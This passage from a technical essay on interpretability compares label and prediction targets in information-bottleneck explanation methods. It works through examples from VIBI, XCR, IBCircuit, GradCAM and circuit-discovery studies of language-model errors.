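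At 99% the ranking still flips, but by only 0.081 bits, so an estimate of mutual information with a larger error could easily get the order wrong. High accuracy makes the difference between the targets hard to measure, but the difference still matters, because the network at 99% ignores the core feature as completely as the one at 50%.

At 50%, as in the Waterbirds test pictures, S and Y are independent, so the cross terms vanish and the contrast is at its largest. For a network that used only the background, the test pictures would separate the two targets far better than the training pictures would.

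Below 50% agreement, the cross terms rise again. At 10%, the network's output carries 0.531 bits about the label, as much as at 90%, because someone who knows how the network behaves can reverse its answer and be right nine times out of ten. Mutual information is the same whatever the values are called, so reversing them doesn't change it. *An information theoretic condition for perfect reconstruction* (Delsol, Rioul and colleagues, 2023) traces this principle to a little-known 1953 paper by Claude Shannon, in which any reversible recoding of a variable counts as the same information. A newly trained decoder can learn the reversal, but the network's own later layers, used as a decoder for the label, would keep giving the wrong answer and so make S look uninformative. At 0% agreement, both features carry a full bit about both targets.

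### When a weak correlation becomes a firm rule

The two targets can disagree even when the network has not copied a strong correlation. In an example from Ashurst and colleagues, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a test from whether their degree is in mathematics or statistics. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%. The most accurate model predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. Because 80% of the men and 20% of the women have mathematics degrees, the pass rates for men and women differ by 1.2 percentage points in the labels but by 60 points in the predictions.

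If there are as many men as women, half the applicants have each degree. The degree then carries only about 0.0003 bits about the label but one bit about the hard prediction. A bottleneck with the label as its target would discard the degree at almost any β, while one with the hard prediction as its target would keep it.

A soft target can change the answer. If the model outputs the probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, a sample from them depends on the degree as weakly as the label does, so the information is again about 0.0003 bits. Whether this figure describes the model properly depends on how people use the model. An employer who reads the probabilities learns that the degree hardly matters, but one who rejects everyone below 0.5 selects entirely by degree.

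### A rare trigger

The previous network was barely better than chance. A much more accurate one can still have a decisive feature that contributes almost nothing to either information score.

Suppose a binary classifier predicts every label correctly, except that a trigger R, such as a small sticker in the corner of the picture, forces it to output 0. R is present in 1% of inputs and is independent of the label, which is again equally likely to be 0 or 1. The classifier is wrong only on the half of the triggered inputs whose label is 1, so its accuracy is 99.5%.

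The trigger carries 0 bits about the label, because the two are independent, and about 0.01 bits about the prediction. The network outputs 1 on 49.5% of inputs, so Ŷ has an entropy of 0.9999 bits. Knowing whether the trigger is present reduces this to 0.99 bits, because the output is certain on the 1% of inputs with the trigger and equally likely to be 0 or 1 on the rest.

Conditioning on the label gives a larger number. When the label is 0, the output is 0 with or without the trigger, so R has nothing to add. When the label is 1, the output is 0 exactly when the trigger is present, so R carries h(0.01) = 0.081 bits. Averaging the two cases gives

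I(R;Ŷ|Y) ≈ 0.04 bits.

This is four times the unconditional figure. In Hamman and Dutta's terms, about 0.01 bits are unique to the prediction and the other 0.03 are synergistic. An output of 0 is common, so it is weak evidence of a trigger on its own, but an output of 0 on an input labelled 1 proves that a trigger is present. By the identity, I(R;Y|Ŷ) must be about 0.03 bits. The gap between the two targets is 0.01 bits, well below the bound of 0.045 bits for a binary classifier with 0.5% error.

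With a label target, a bottleneck that already has the core feature has no reason to keep the trigger R at any positive β, because R would increase the penalty by 0.081β and add no information about the label. With a prediction target, R adds 0.04 bits to what the core feature provides, so an ideal bottleneck would keep it for any β below about 0.5. A practical bottleneck could easily fail to keep R because the gain is so small, especially if it overestimates the penalty.

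Measures of spurious correlation that use only labels also miss the trigger. *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) scores a spurious feature by the information about the label that is unique to it and absent from the core features. This score can't exceed the feature's total information about the label, so it is zero for the trigger. It is also zero for S in the earlier example, because C already determines the label. These scores correctly describe the dataset, since predicting Y requires neither S nor the trigger, but they can't be used to determine whether a particular network uses either feature.

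I(Z;Ŷ|Y) is better suited to finding such features, but it can miss others that the network depends on. If a network makes no errors, H(Ŷ|Y) = 0, so I(Z;Ŷ|Y) is zero for every feature. In the trigger example, it is zero for the core feature, which decides the output on 99% of inputs. It measures how features relate to differences between the network's predictions and the labels, so I(Z;Ŷ) is still needed to describe the correct answers.

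*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) proves that when I(Z;Ŷ|Y) is small, any bounded test can detect only a small covariance between the feature and the prediction among inputs with the same label, on average over the labels. This does not limit the effect on a single input. For the trigger, the average covariance is about 0.005 in magnitude, yet every triggered input with label 1 gets the wrong answer.

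If the trigger is rarer, appearing in one input out of 10,000, accuracy rises to 99.995%. The trigger's information about the prediction falls to about 0.0001 bits, or about 0.0007 bits given the label, but its effect on an input that contains it stays the same. High accuracy therefore guarantees that the gap between the two targets is small on average, but not that the bottleneck has found every feature that can decide the output.

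Dividing I(Z;Ŷ|Y) by H(Ŷ|Y), the total uncertainty about the prediction once the label is known, can make rare features more visible. The trigger then scores 100% at any frequency, because it accounts for every error. Estimating the ratio still requires labelled inputs on which the trigger causes errors. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would contain only about one with the trigger, and there is an even chance that the network would classify it correctly because its label was 0.

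## Four ways to build the bottleneck

The calculations so far mostly assumed a decoder that extracts all the information Z contains about the target. A working method needs an actual decoder, either a new model or the network's own later layers with frozen weights.

The choice between training a new decoder and keeping the network's own later layers is independent of the choice of target. There are therefore four combinations, and researchers have built all four. Bang and colleagues train a new decoder to imitate the network's predictions, and Liu and colleagues train one on the labels. Schulz and colleagues keep the network's later layers and score them on the correct class. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the later layers, but compares their output with that of the undisturbed network. The two choices are easy to confuse, because a method that runs the network's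 own layers seems to explain the network's prediction even if its loss contains the label.

### Missing information and unread information

The decoder's cross-entropy is H(Y|Z) plus a divergence that measures the decoder's own error. Splitting H(Y|Z) as well gives three terms. For a target Y, which may be the label or the prediction,

CE = H(Y|X) + [I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y)] + E[D(p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z))].

H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the target that remains given the whole input, and no bottleneck can change it. The bracketed term is the missing information, meaning information about the target that is in X but not in Z. The divergence measures the unread information, which is in Z but which the decoder doesn't use or uses incorrectly.

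A new decoder with enough capacity and training data can make the unread term small, so the decoder's cross-entropy mostly reflects what Z contains. Frozen later layers can't adapt to Z, so the optimisation has to find a Z that those layers can use.

The earlier example with a core feature C and a spurious feature S shows how much this matters. C always equals the label, S agrees with it 90% of the time, and the network answers from S alone. Suppose the network gives probability 0.9 to the class that S indicates, and the bottleneck must keep one feature and replace the other with a random value. Either feature costs 1 bit of compression penalty, so the lower cross-entropy decides which one it keeps:

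| Target and decoder | Cross-entropy if only C is kept | Cross-entropy if only S is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Label, new decoder | 0 bits | 0.469 bits |
| Hard prediction, new decoder | 0.469 bits | 0 bits |
| Label, own later layers | 1.737 bits | 0.469 bits |
| Hard prediction, own later layers | 1.737 bits | 0.152 bits |

With a label target, the bottleneck keeps C if a new decoder is used and S if the network's own layers do the decoding. When only C survives, Z determines the label completely, so no information is missing. But the later layers respond only to S, which is now random, so all 1.737 bits are unread. In this example, a label target finds the feature the network uses as long as the network's own layers do the decoding.

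That result holds on average over inputs. On a single input where S indicates the wrong class, the loss against the label is 3.32 bits if S is kept and averages 1.74 bits if S is replaced with a random value. A method that fits a separate bottleneck to each input, with the label as the target, would therefore discard S on exactly the inputs where S caused the error. With the model's prediction as the target, it would keep S on those inputs too.

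### A new decoder that imitates the model

Bang and colleagues call their method VIBI, for "variational information bottleneck for interpretation". It treats the network as a black box and needs only its inputs and outputs. It works as follows:

1. Divide the input into chunks, such as the words of a review or patches of 4×4 pixels.
2. Have a selector network assign each chunk a probability, and draw k chunks accordingly. The result is a mask M.
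3. Set all the other chunks to zero. The masked input is the bottleneck variable Z.
4. Have a second network, the approximator, guess the black box's output from Z.

The selector and the approximator train together to minimise

E[−log q(ŷ|z)] + β E[D(p(m|x) ‖ r(m))],

where p(m|x) is the selector's distribution over masks and r(m) is a fixed distribution that ignores the input. The first term is the cross-entropy against the black box's output. The second penalizes a selection that varies with the input.

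This second term does not limit what the selected chunks contain. Bang and colleagues derive it from the inequality I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;M) + H(X), which places no useful limit on I(X;Z) because I(X;Z) can never exceed H(X). Most of the compression comes from limiting the number of chunks, k.

Their results fit this reading. At β = 100, an exact bottleneck would carry no information, but the approximator matched the black box on 73.4% of movie reviews using a single sentence from each, compared with 72.7% at β = 0.

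Setting β = 0 removes the compression term and gives L2X, the method from *Learning to Explain*. Comparing the two methods therefore shows what that term contributes.

Drawing a mask is a discrete choice, which gradients can't pass through, so VIBI and L2X train with a smooth approximation in which the unselected chunks keep small non-zero values. Bang and colleagues noticed that information can leak through these values, so they measured how often the approximator's answer matches the black box's with two kinds of mask. "Approximator fidelity" uses the smooth mask, and "rationale fidelity" uses a strict mask that sets everything unselected to zero.

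| Chunks kept | L2X, smooth mask | VIBI, smooth mask | L2X, strict mask | VIBI, strict mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: 1 sentence | 87.6% | 87.7% | 72.7% | 73.1% |
| Reviews: 5 words | 73.8% | 74.4% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| Reviews: 3 five-word phrases | 83.3% | 83.5% | 69.4% | 66.0% |
| Digits: 4 patches of 4×4 | 95.3% | 94.8% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| Digits: 10 patches of 4×4 | 96.5% | 96.7% | 83.5% | 93.3% |

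The strict figures matter more because readers of the explanation see only the selected chunks. With four patches of a digit, VIBI's fidelity falls from 94.8% to 77.5% once the leak is closed, because the higher figure depended partly on pixels that the explanation presents as unselected.

VIBI beats L2X in most of the strict comparisons, but the effect of β is erratic. With six patches of a digit, strict fidelity was 51.1% at β = 0, 85.8% at β = 0.001 and 70.6% at β = 0.01. Bang and colleagues ran each method three times and reported the best result. These results are fairly weak evidence that the compression term helps.

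They also compared VIBI with LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for explaining individual predictions. With one sentence kept, approximator fidelity was 87.7% for VIBI, 72.7% for LIME and 49.5% for SHAP. However, LIME and SHAP used sparse linear approximators, whereas VIBI used a deep network. Some of the gap may come from VIBI's stronger approximator rather than from better sentence selection.

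Bang and colleagues showed workers five keywords from each review and asked them to judge the review's sentiment. The workers' answers matched the black box's output 44.7% of the time with VIBI's keywords and 35.6% with L2X's. The test can't show which target the keywords reflect, because it included only reviews that the black box had classified correctly, and for those the label and the hard prediction are the same.

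Even high strict fidelity does not show what the network relies on. In the example with C and S, a new decoder that is given only C would match 90% of the network's hard predictions, although the network does not use C. A selector can also encode the answer in its choice of chunks.

### A new decoder trained on labels

Liu and colleagues' method, XCR, keeps VIBI's loss but uses the original label as the target, so the approximator learns to predict the true class from the selected patches.

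After this change, the selector learns to find patches from images and labels alone, without the black box. It would learn the same selection for any network we wanted to explain, even an untrained one, so the patches it selects describe the dataset.

Liu and colleagues give a second reason, besides accuracy, to drop imitation. Methods like L2X use only the black box's inputs and outputs, so their explanations may reflect the selector and the approximator more than the black box's internal structure. This is a good objection to using a new decoder, but changing the target to the label doesn't answer it, because the decoder is still new and the black box is no longer used at all. Using the network's own layers would address the objection more directly.

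The argument from accuracy is also weaker for their own network than for the ones they cite. Their standard network reached 96.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 79.8% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where the model they cite reached over 95%. By the Fano bound, a feature's information about the label and about the hard prediction can differ by up to 0.37 of a possible 3.32 bits on CIFAR-10, and by up to 2.07 of a possible 6.64 bits on CIFAR-100. The real differences may be much smaller, but the limit on CIFAR-100 is too large for accuracy alone to justify swapping the targets.

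Their direct comparison on CIFAR-10 is hard to interpret. The imitating version scored higher with 16 of an image's 256 patches (by 9.9 percentage points at β = 0.1), and the label version scored higher with 64 (by 4.2 points at the same β). With 32 patches, the label version scored higher at two of the three values of β, but in one of those cases the imitating version scored only 33.4%, which looks like a failed training run. On CIFAR-100, the label version scored higher in all four reported comparisons, for example 56.7% against 49.6% with 64 patches and β = 0.01.

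These percentages are the approximator's accuracy. When Liu and colleagues describe their metrics, they do not say whether a correct answer is one that matches the label or one that matches the black box's output.

The black box's error rate limits how much this ambiguity could matter. For any one approximator, the two scores differ by at most that rate, which is about 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, so the difference between two approximators can shift by at most 8 points. The imitating version, which leads by 9.9 points with 16 patches, would still lead under either way of scoring, but the label version might lose its 4.2-point lead with 64 patches. On CIFAR-100 the possible shift is about 40 points, far larger than any reported difference.

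Another of their measures, "average drop", uses the black box as the decoder again. It compares the probability the black box gives a class on the full image with the probability it gives on the selected patches alone, and a smaller drop is better. With 16 patches and β = 0.1, the average drop was 72% for the imitating version and 36% for the label version, even though the imitating version had the more accurate approximator. With 32 patches and β = 0.01, the imitating version had by far the less accurate approximator, but its average drop was 6.5%, against 53.9% for the label version. A set of patches can evidently work well for one decoder and badly for another, but results this uneven don't favor either target.

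A new decoder can also work on the network's activations. *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this to detect hallucinations in vision-language models, which generate text about images. A hallucination here is a statement that doesn't match the image. The method collects the outputs of all the attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text and image. An encoder compresses these outputs into 256 noisy numbers, and a linear decoder predicts from these whether the statement is a hallucination. The loss is the cross-entropy plus a compression penalty with β of at most 0.0003.

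The target in VIB-Probe records whether the model's output is wrong, rather than what the picture shows or what the model wrote. In M-HalDetect, one of the test datasets, experts marked each segment of a generated description, and about a quarter of the segments were hallucinations. Because the target comes from people, VIB-Probe is closest to the methods that use human labels.

This can change what the bottleneck has to keep. In the example with C and S, the network errs exactly when the two features differ. Neither feature alone carries any information about whether there is an error, but together they determine it, so a bottleneck that targets errors would need both.

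VIB-Probe detected hallucinations slightly better than the strongest earlier method. On M-HalDetect, its area under the precision–recall curve, averaged over four models, was 80.4 out of 100, compared with 78.5 for the earlier method. The compression penalty seems to have contributed a good deal, since removing it lowered the score for LLaVA-v1.5-7B from 82.4 to 71.9.

Good detection shows that the heads' outputs contain information about errors, but the model may not use that information. Zhang and colleagues therefore also intervened when the predicted risk was high. They scaled down the outputs of the heads with the strongest effect on the probe's risk score and generated the word again. In image captions from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a sentence-level measure of hallucinated objects fell from 59.3 to 44.9. This result is better evidence than the probe's accuracy that these heads affect the output.

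### The network's own layers, scored on the correct class

In ResNet-50, Schulz and colleagues place their bottleneck after the third group of convolutional layers, where the representation T still has a spatial layout. Each feature of T becomes

Z = λT + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with the feature's usual mean μ and variance σ². At λ = 1 the feature passes through intact, and at λ = 0 the later layers receive only noise. The noise matches the usual size of the activations, but this alone doesn't guarantee that the mixture resembles a normal activation pattern.

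The information cost of a feature with activation t is the divergence between the distribution of its noisy value and that of pure noise. For a given λ it is

−ln(1 − λ) + [(1 − λ)² − 1]/2 + λ²(t − μ)²/(2σ²)

nats. It is zero at λ = 0 and grows without limit as λ approaches 1. At λ = 0.5, an activation one standard deviation from the mean costs 0.64 bits, and one at three standard deviations costs 2.08 bits. Letting an unusual activation through is more expensive because it tells the later layers more.

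The loss is the cross-entropy for the correct class plus β times the average information cost. In the version that Schulz and colleagues recommend, the optimisation starts afresh for every image:

1. Set λ to about 0.993 everywhere, so that almost everything passes through.
2. Make ten copies of the image, each with different noise, and run them through the network.
3. Adjust λ to lower the loss, with some smoothing between neighbouring locations, and repeat for ten steps.
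4. Add up the cost over all the features at each location, and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

The result is a heatmap in bits per pixel. In one picture of monkeys in a tree, the faces receive up to 3 bits per pixel and the tree almost none. The calculation treats the features as independent, which they are not, so it can overestimate the information but not underestimate it. A score of zero therefore reliably means that noise has completely replaced that region.

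Schulz and colleagues describe the resulting guarantee in two ways. In their abstract, they say that regions with scores near zero are unnecessary for the network's decision, while in their conclusion they refer to correct classification. The loss uses the correct class, which supports the second version. The two agree whenever the network is right, but ResNet-50's top answer was right on only 76.0% of the test images. They also point out that the network may still use a zero-scored region when there is no noise, so the guarantee is only that the rest of the image is enough.

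The label affects the network's answers. With the bottleneck, at the β that Schulz and colleagues chose, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 98.4%. They explain that the optimisation learns to suppress evidence against the correct class.

The gain comes from the unread part of the cross-entropy. An undisturbed network that makes errors uses some of the information in T incorrectly, and noise can improve its output by removing whatever caused the errors. A soft prediction target would offer no such gain, because the undisturbed network already reproduces its own output exactly and noise can only make the match worse.

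The 98.4% also does not measure how much the images reveal about their labels. The optimisation uses each image's label to set λ, so the label affects Z directly, and the chain Y – X – Z no longer holds. Z can then contain information about the label that X lacks.

A second version, the readout bottleneck, avoids this by training another network to choose λ from the activations, with labels used only during training. At the same β, its accuracy was 66.0%, below that of the undisturbed network. Using the predicted class in the loss of the per-image version would also restore the chain, because the prediction is a function of the input.

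Schulz and colleagues evaluated the heatmaps using boxes that people had drawn around the main object in 11,849 images. For a box of n pixels, they counted how many of the n highest-scoring pixels lay inside it. On ResNet-50, their method scored 0.620, compared with 0.468 for the best earlier method, GuidedGrad-CAM, and 0.167 for random scores.

This test measures how closely a heatmap matches where people say the object is. Schulz and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that highlights the train tracks in a picture of a locomotive. The heatmap may be wrong, or the network may use the tracks, in which case a faithful heatmap would get a low score.

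Schulz and colleagues also tested heatmaps against the network's own response. They erased square tiles from each image, starting with either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored ones, and tracked the probability of the target class. A good heatmap produces a large gap between the two curves. On ResNet-50, their method scored 0.572 against 0.565 for GuidedGrad-CAM with small tiles, and 0.571 against 0.577 with larger ones. Their method had led by 0.152 in agreement with people's boxes, but here the two practically tied, even though they had tuned its settings on this kind of test.

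They also checked that the heatmaps depend on the network. When they replaced the final layer's weights with random ones, the similarity between the new and original heatmaps fell by about 0.4, on a scale where identical images score 1. A selector trained by XCR would fail this check because it never uses the network. Both methods use labels as the target, but only the one with the network's own decoder gives an explanation that changes with the network.

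### The network's own layers, compared with its own output

IBCircuit applies nearly the same noise to language models but uses the model's own prediction as the target. It searches for a circuit, a small set of components that is enough to perform a particular task. The candidates are either attention heads or edges, which are the connections between components.

For heads, each output h is mixed with noise ε to give λh + (1 − λ)ε, as in Schulz and colleagues' method. For edges, every connection has its own λ, so one later component may receive a clean copy of a head's output while another receives mostly noise. One set of λ values applies to all the prompts in a task, whereas Schulz and colleagues fit a new set to each image.

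The loss compares the model's output with and without noise:

E[D(p(ŷ|x) ‖ q(ŷ|z))] + β × information cost.

Here p is the undisturbed model's distribution over the next token and q is the distribution under noise, so this is a soft prediction target. The divergence is the cross-entropy minus H(Ŷ|X), which leaves

[I(X;Ŷ) − I(Z;Ŷ)] + unread information.

Both parts are zero for the undisturbed model. A component gets a high λ if noise in it would destroy information about the output or leave it in a form that the later layers can't use.

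The penalty for each head uses the formula given above for image features. Bian and colleagues derive it correctly in their appendix, but the summed version in their main text takes the logarithm of a negative number, so it is unusable as printed. After training, they keep the heads or edges with the highest λ, up to a chosen number.

The main tests of the method used GPT-2, an older language model, and two tasks that earlier researchers had analysed in detail. In the indirect-object task, the prompt is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". In the greater-than task, the prompt describes a war that lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17–, and any two-digit ending above 41 is correct.

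IBCircuit recovered the heads in the known indirect-object circuit better than the methods it was compared with. On the greater-than task, it did worse than ACDC, a method that tests edges one at a time and removes those with little effect. Bian and colleagues suggest that greater-than is harder to learn because it has no single right answer.

With a prediction target, the number of right answers should not matter in itself, because the full model's distribution is a well-defined target in both tasks. A more specific explanation is that matching this distribution requires details that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose the full model gives 45% of its probability to the earlier half of the valid years and 45% to the later half. A circuit that gives them 80% and 10% still puts 90% on valid years, yet its divergence from the full model is 0.60 bits. IBCircuit may be keeping heads that affect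 only how probability is divided among the valid years.

Bian and colleagues evaluated circuits using measures with both kinds of target. Logit difference is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", before the softmax. For the greater-than task, the equivalent is the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones. Both measures are higher when the model favors the correct answer, so they use a label target. The KL divergence from the full model's output uses a prediction target.

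The two can rank circuits in opposite orders. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 60%, "John" 10% and everything else 30%, and compare two circuits:

| Circuit | "Mary" | "John" | Everything else | Logit difference | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the full model's output | 60% | 10% | 30% | 1.79 | 0 bits |
| More confident circuit | 90% | 1% | 9% | 4.50 | 0.50 bits |

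By logit difference, the more confident circuit is much better. By KL divergence it is worse, because it has probably lost components that made the full model hesitate. Those components are part of how the model produces its answer, even though they make the answer less certain. (The KL figure assumes that the other words keep their relative probabilities.)

Bian and colleagues' results show signs of this conflict. On the indirect-object task, IBCircuit reached a higher logit difference than the other methods when the circuit had few heads. With more than 90 heads, its logit difference was around 4, lower than that of the other methods, although larger circuits had lower KL divergence. Bian and colleagues argue that small differences in an already large logit difference don't matter. That is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce the full model, since a larger logit difference isn't in itself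 an advantage for that purpose.

A second case is a variant of IBCircuit that switches heads on or off instead of blending in noise, tested on the greater-than task. Bian and colleagues describe the results inconsistently, but on the reading that fits their conclusion, this variant favored the valid years more strongly than the noise-based version when circuits had fewer than about 45 heads. All the circuits of that size diverged considerably from the full model, so they gave little weight to the variant's advantage. In effect, they used the prediction target to decide which label-based results counted. They preferred the noise-based version, which did better with more heads.

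The results for edges were more consistent. IBCircuit outperformed ACDC and edge attribution patching, a faster gradient-based method, on both tasks and both kinds of measure. On greater-than, its KL divergence stayed below 0.15 even for very sparse circuits, and the probability of valid years stayed more than 50 percentage points above that of invalid years. On the larger GPT-2 XL, it had a better logit difference than edge attribution patching when circuits contained 30,000 to 70,000 of the model's about 2.2 million edges.

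IBCircuit is trained with Gaussian noise, but to evaluate its circuits, Bian and colleagues replaced the excluded heads' outputs with activations from altered prompts, for example ones with other names in place of Mary and John. IBCircuit doesn't need such prompts to find a circuit, which is one of its practical advantages. But even if replacing a head's output with noise has little effect on the later layers, replacing it with activations for another name may still lead to a wrong answer, so a circuit's score also depends on what replaces the excluded parts.

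## Inputs the model gets wrong

A network's answer can differ from the label because the network is wrong, because the label is wrong, or because the input has more than one acceptable answer. All three count as errors in an accuracy score. In all three cases, a bottleneck with a label target keeps evidence for the label, even if the annotator made a mistake, while one with a prediction target keeps evidence for the network's answer without using the label.

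### A tiger shark classified as a hammerhead

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, shows a tiger shark that ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, misclassifies as a hammerhead. Cai explained the prediction with GradCAM, which makes a heatmap by weighting a layer's activation maps by their effect on a chosen class's score. With "hammerhead" as the chosen class, the heatmap highlights the shark's tail. For correctly classified pictures of the two species, the heatmaps cover the whole body. Cai suggests that a user could infer that the network confused the two species because their tails are similar.

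GradCAM, though not a bottleneck, requires the same choice between the true class and the predicted one. According to Cai, earlier studies often used the true label or looked only at correctly classified images. Cai chose the predicted class because an explanation should also account for wrong answers, and because using the true label mixes the network's accuracy into the measure of explanation quality. In practice, the prediction is often all that a user has. These are good reasons for using the predicted class, but the shark picture is weak evidence about the tail because it is a single example. Confirming the explanation would require altering the tail to see whether the answer changes.

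Cai also proves a formula that shows how the two choices are related. Let E_k be the GradCAM heatmap for the raw score of class k, before negative values are set to zero, and let p_k be the probability of that class. The heatmap for the probability of class c is then

p_c Σ p_k (E_c − E_k),

summed over all the other classes k. If tiger shark (t) and hammerhead (h) have practically all the probability, the heatmap is p_t p_h (E_t − E_h) for the true class and p_t p_h (E_h − E_t) for the predicted one. They are the same heatmap with opposite signs. GradCAM normally displays only positive values, so the two final pictures would have no highlighted region in common. (Cai's shark heatmap combines the raw score with the logarithm of the probability, so its counterpart for the true class would not be an exact mirror image.)

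Schulz and colleagues' bottleneck, which adjusts the noise separately for each image, behaves in a similar way. Suppose that the tail adds 3 to the hammerhead score, markings on the flank add 2 to the tiger shark score, and noise over either region removes its contribution. With only these two classes, the losses are as follows:

| Regions kept | Cross-entropy, true class | Cross-entropy, predicted class | Divergence from the full output (soft prediction) |
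|---|---|---|---|
| Tail and flank | 1.89 bits | 0.45 bits | 0 bits |
| Flank only | 0.18 bits | 3.07 bits | 1.45 bits |
| Tail only | 4.40 bits | 0.07 bits | 0.39 bits |
| Neither | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.16 bits |

When the target is the true class, the bottleneck keeps the flank and covers the tail, which raises the probability of "tiger shark" from 27% to 88%. The heatmap then shows the network's evidence for the right answer but hides the cause of the mistake. The predicted class is the better target for investigating the mistake, because the bottleneck then keeps the tail.

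However, targeting the predicted class also shows only one side of the evidence. Covering the flank raises the probability of "hammerhead" from 73% to 95%, so the bottleneck removes the evidence that lowered the network's confidence. Only the soft prediction favors keeping both regions. If the compression penalty is too high to keep both, the soft target leads to keeping neither, because the tail alone reproduces the original output less well than pure noise does.

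### Competing mechanisms in language models

Some of a network's internal components can also favor the right answer while others favor a wrong one. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied this in seven language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt was an unfinished line of code, such as "print(str(str(454", and the model had to close the parentheses. All the models have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the task is to choose the right one of four tokens. Each of the four lengths had 350 training prompts and 150 test prompts.

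Every model got at least 99% right when the answer was one or two parentheses. Longer answers were much harder for some of them:

| Model | Three parentheses | Four parentheses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

Rai and colleagues then examined the attention heads and feed-forward neurons that contribute directly to the final scores. They converted each component's output into scores for the four tokens and counted how often the correct token scored highest. They call a component's mechanism "sound" if the component reaches 70% accuracy on more than one length. Such components are rare. Of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, three reached 70% on two lengths and one on three, while another 38 reached it on only one. One head in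 CodeLlama was almost always right on all four lengths, which is better than the full model's average of 96%. Most components raised the scores of wrong tokens along with the right one.

Rai and colleagues conclude that the models make errors when unreliable mechanisms outweigh the sound ones. To test this, they multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both of the longer answers. With 20 heads amplified, CodeLlama's score on HumanEval, a general coding benchmark, barely changed (30.5% to 29.9%), and Llama2's rose from 11.6% to 17.1%. The method also helped somewhat with arithmetic, raising Pythia's accuracy at multiplication from 14.4% to 34.7%.

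Rai and colleagues used a label target, since they ranked components by whether each one promotes the correct token. A bottleneck that kept the model's own later layers and targeted the label would also tend to preserve the sound heads. It couldn't amplify them, but it could add noise to the components that compete with them. On prompts the model gets wrong, a prediction target would tend to preserve the components that promote the wrong token, so it is more useful for explaining the error, while the label target is more useful for repairing the model.

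Suppose all four lengths are equally common, and GPT-2 XL answers with two parentheses whenever three or four are needed. The label then has 2 bits of entropy, but the hard prediction has only 0.81, because the model answers with one parenthesis a quarter of the time and two the rest. A head that distinguishes three from four adds information about the label but none about the prediction. A bottleneck for the hard prediction would discard that head, even though amplifying it might correct the model.

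The experiment is better evidence about the mechanisms that work than about the faulty ones. Boosting a head can correct an answer without revealing what made it wrong. In Pythia, boosting either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%, so very different interventions can correct the same error. Silencing the components that promote the wrong token would test more directly whether they cause the error.

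### Studying only correct answers

For comparison, Rai and colleagues also looked for a circuit for each answer length. Here they replaced every prompt that the model got wrong with one it got right. They say that this reduces noise in the estimated importance of each component, and that Nikankin and colleagues did the same in an earlier study of arithmetic. They skipped the circuit for models that never got a sub-task right. As a result, they have no four-parenthesis circuit for any of the GPT-2 models, whose errors most need explaining.

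The filter makes sense for a study of how a model succeeds. The method measures how far the probability of the correct token falls when a component's output is replaced, and that probability can't fall far if it is already low. But the filtered data, like the correctly classified reviews in Bang and colleagues' test, can't distinguish a label target from a hard prediction target, because the two are the same on every input. A soft prediction can still differ from both.

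Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a milder filter, keeping only tasks on which a model has reasonable accuracy. This leaves many errors in some datasets, such as the indirect-object prompts with three people, where GPT-2 is right only 60.8% of the time. The paper measures faithfulness by logit difference, which uses a label target, so a circuit that outperforms the model scores above 1.

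Rai, Geva and Yao's main result shows another way errors can be overlooked. They searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of addition problems and entity-binding prompts, which ask which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Circuits found on either task alone did poorly on the other, with scores of −0.17 and 0.12. The mixed circuit shared 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the entity-binding circuit. A single circuit with good scores can therefore combine separate mechanisms. They add that averaging importance scores over a whole dataset may only partly recover a mechanism that few examples use. If errors are rare and have their own causes, they often depend on such mechanisms.

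Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits reproduce the full model's errors. They split the prompts by whether the model answers correctly, then measured how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model in each group. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. The table gives the results when average activations replace everything outside the circuit. The third column is the circuit's preference for the correct name, scaled so that the full model scores 1.

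| Circuit | Same answer when the model is right | Preference for the correct name | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.5% | 0.96 | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 1.17 | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 0.99 | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 1.49 | 11.4% |

The hand-made circuit looks nearly perfect in the third column but reproduces fewer than one in six of the model's errors. Edge Pruning's circuit prefers the correct name much more strongly than the model does, so it gets a higher label-based score for failing to reproduce the model's errors.

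ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning all searched for circuits that match the model's own output distribution, but this soft prediction target was not enough to preserve the model's errors. One reason is that errors made up only about 1% of the prompts used in the search. A circuit that diverges from the model's output by 2 bits on every error adds only 0.02 bits to the average loss.

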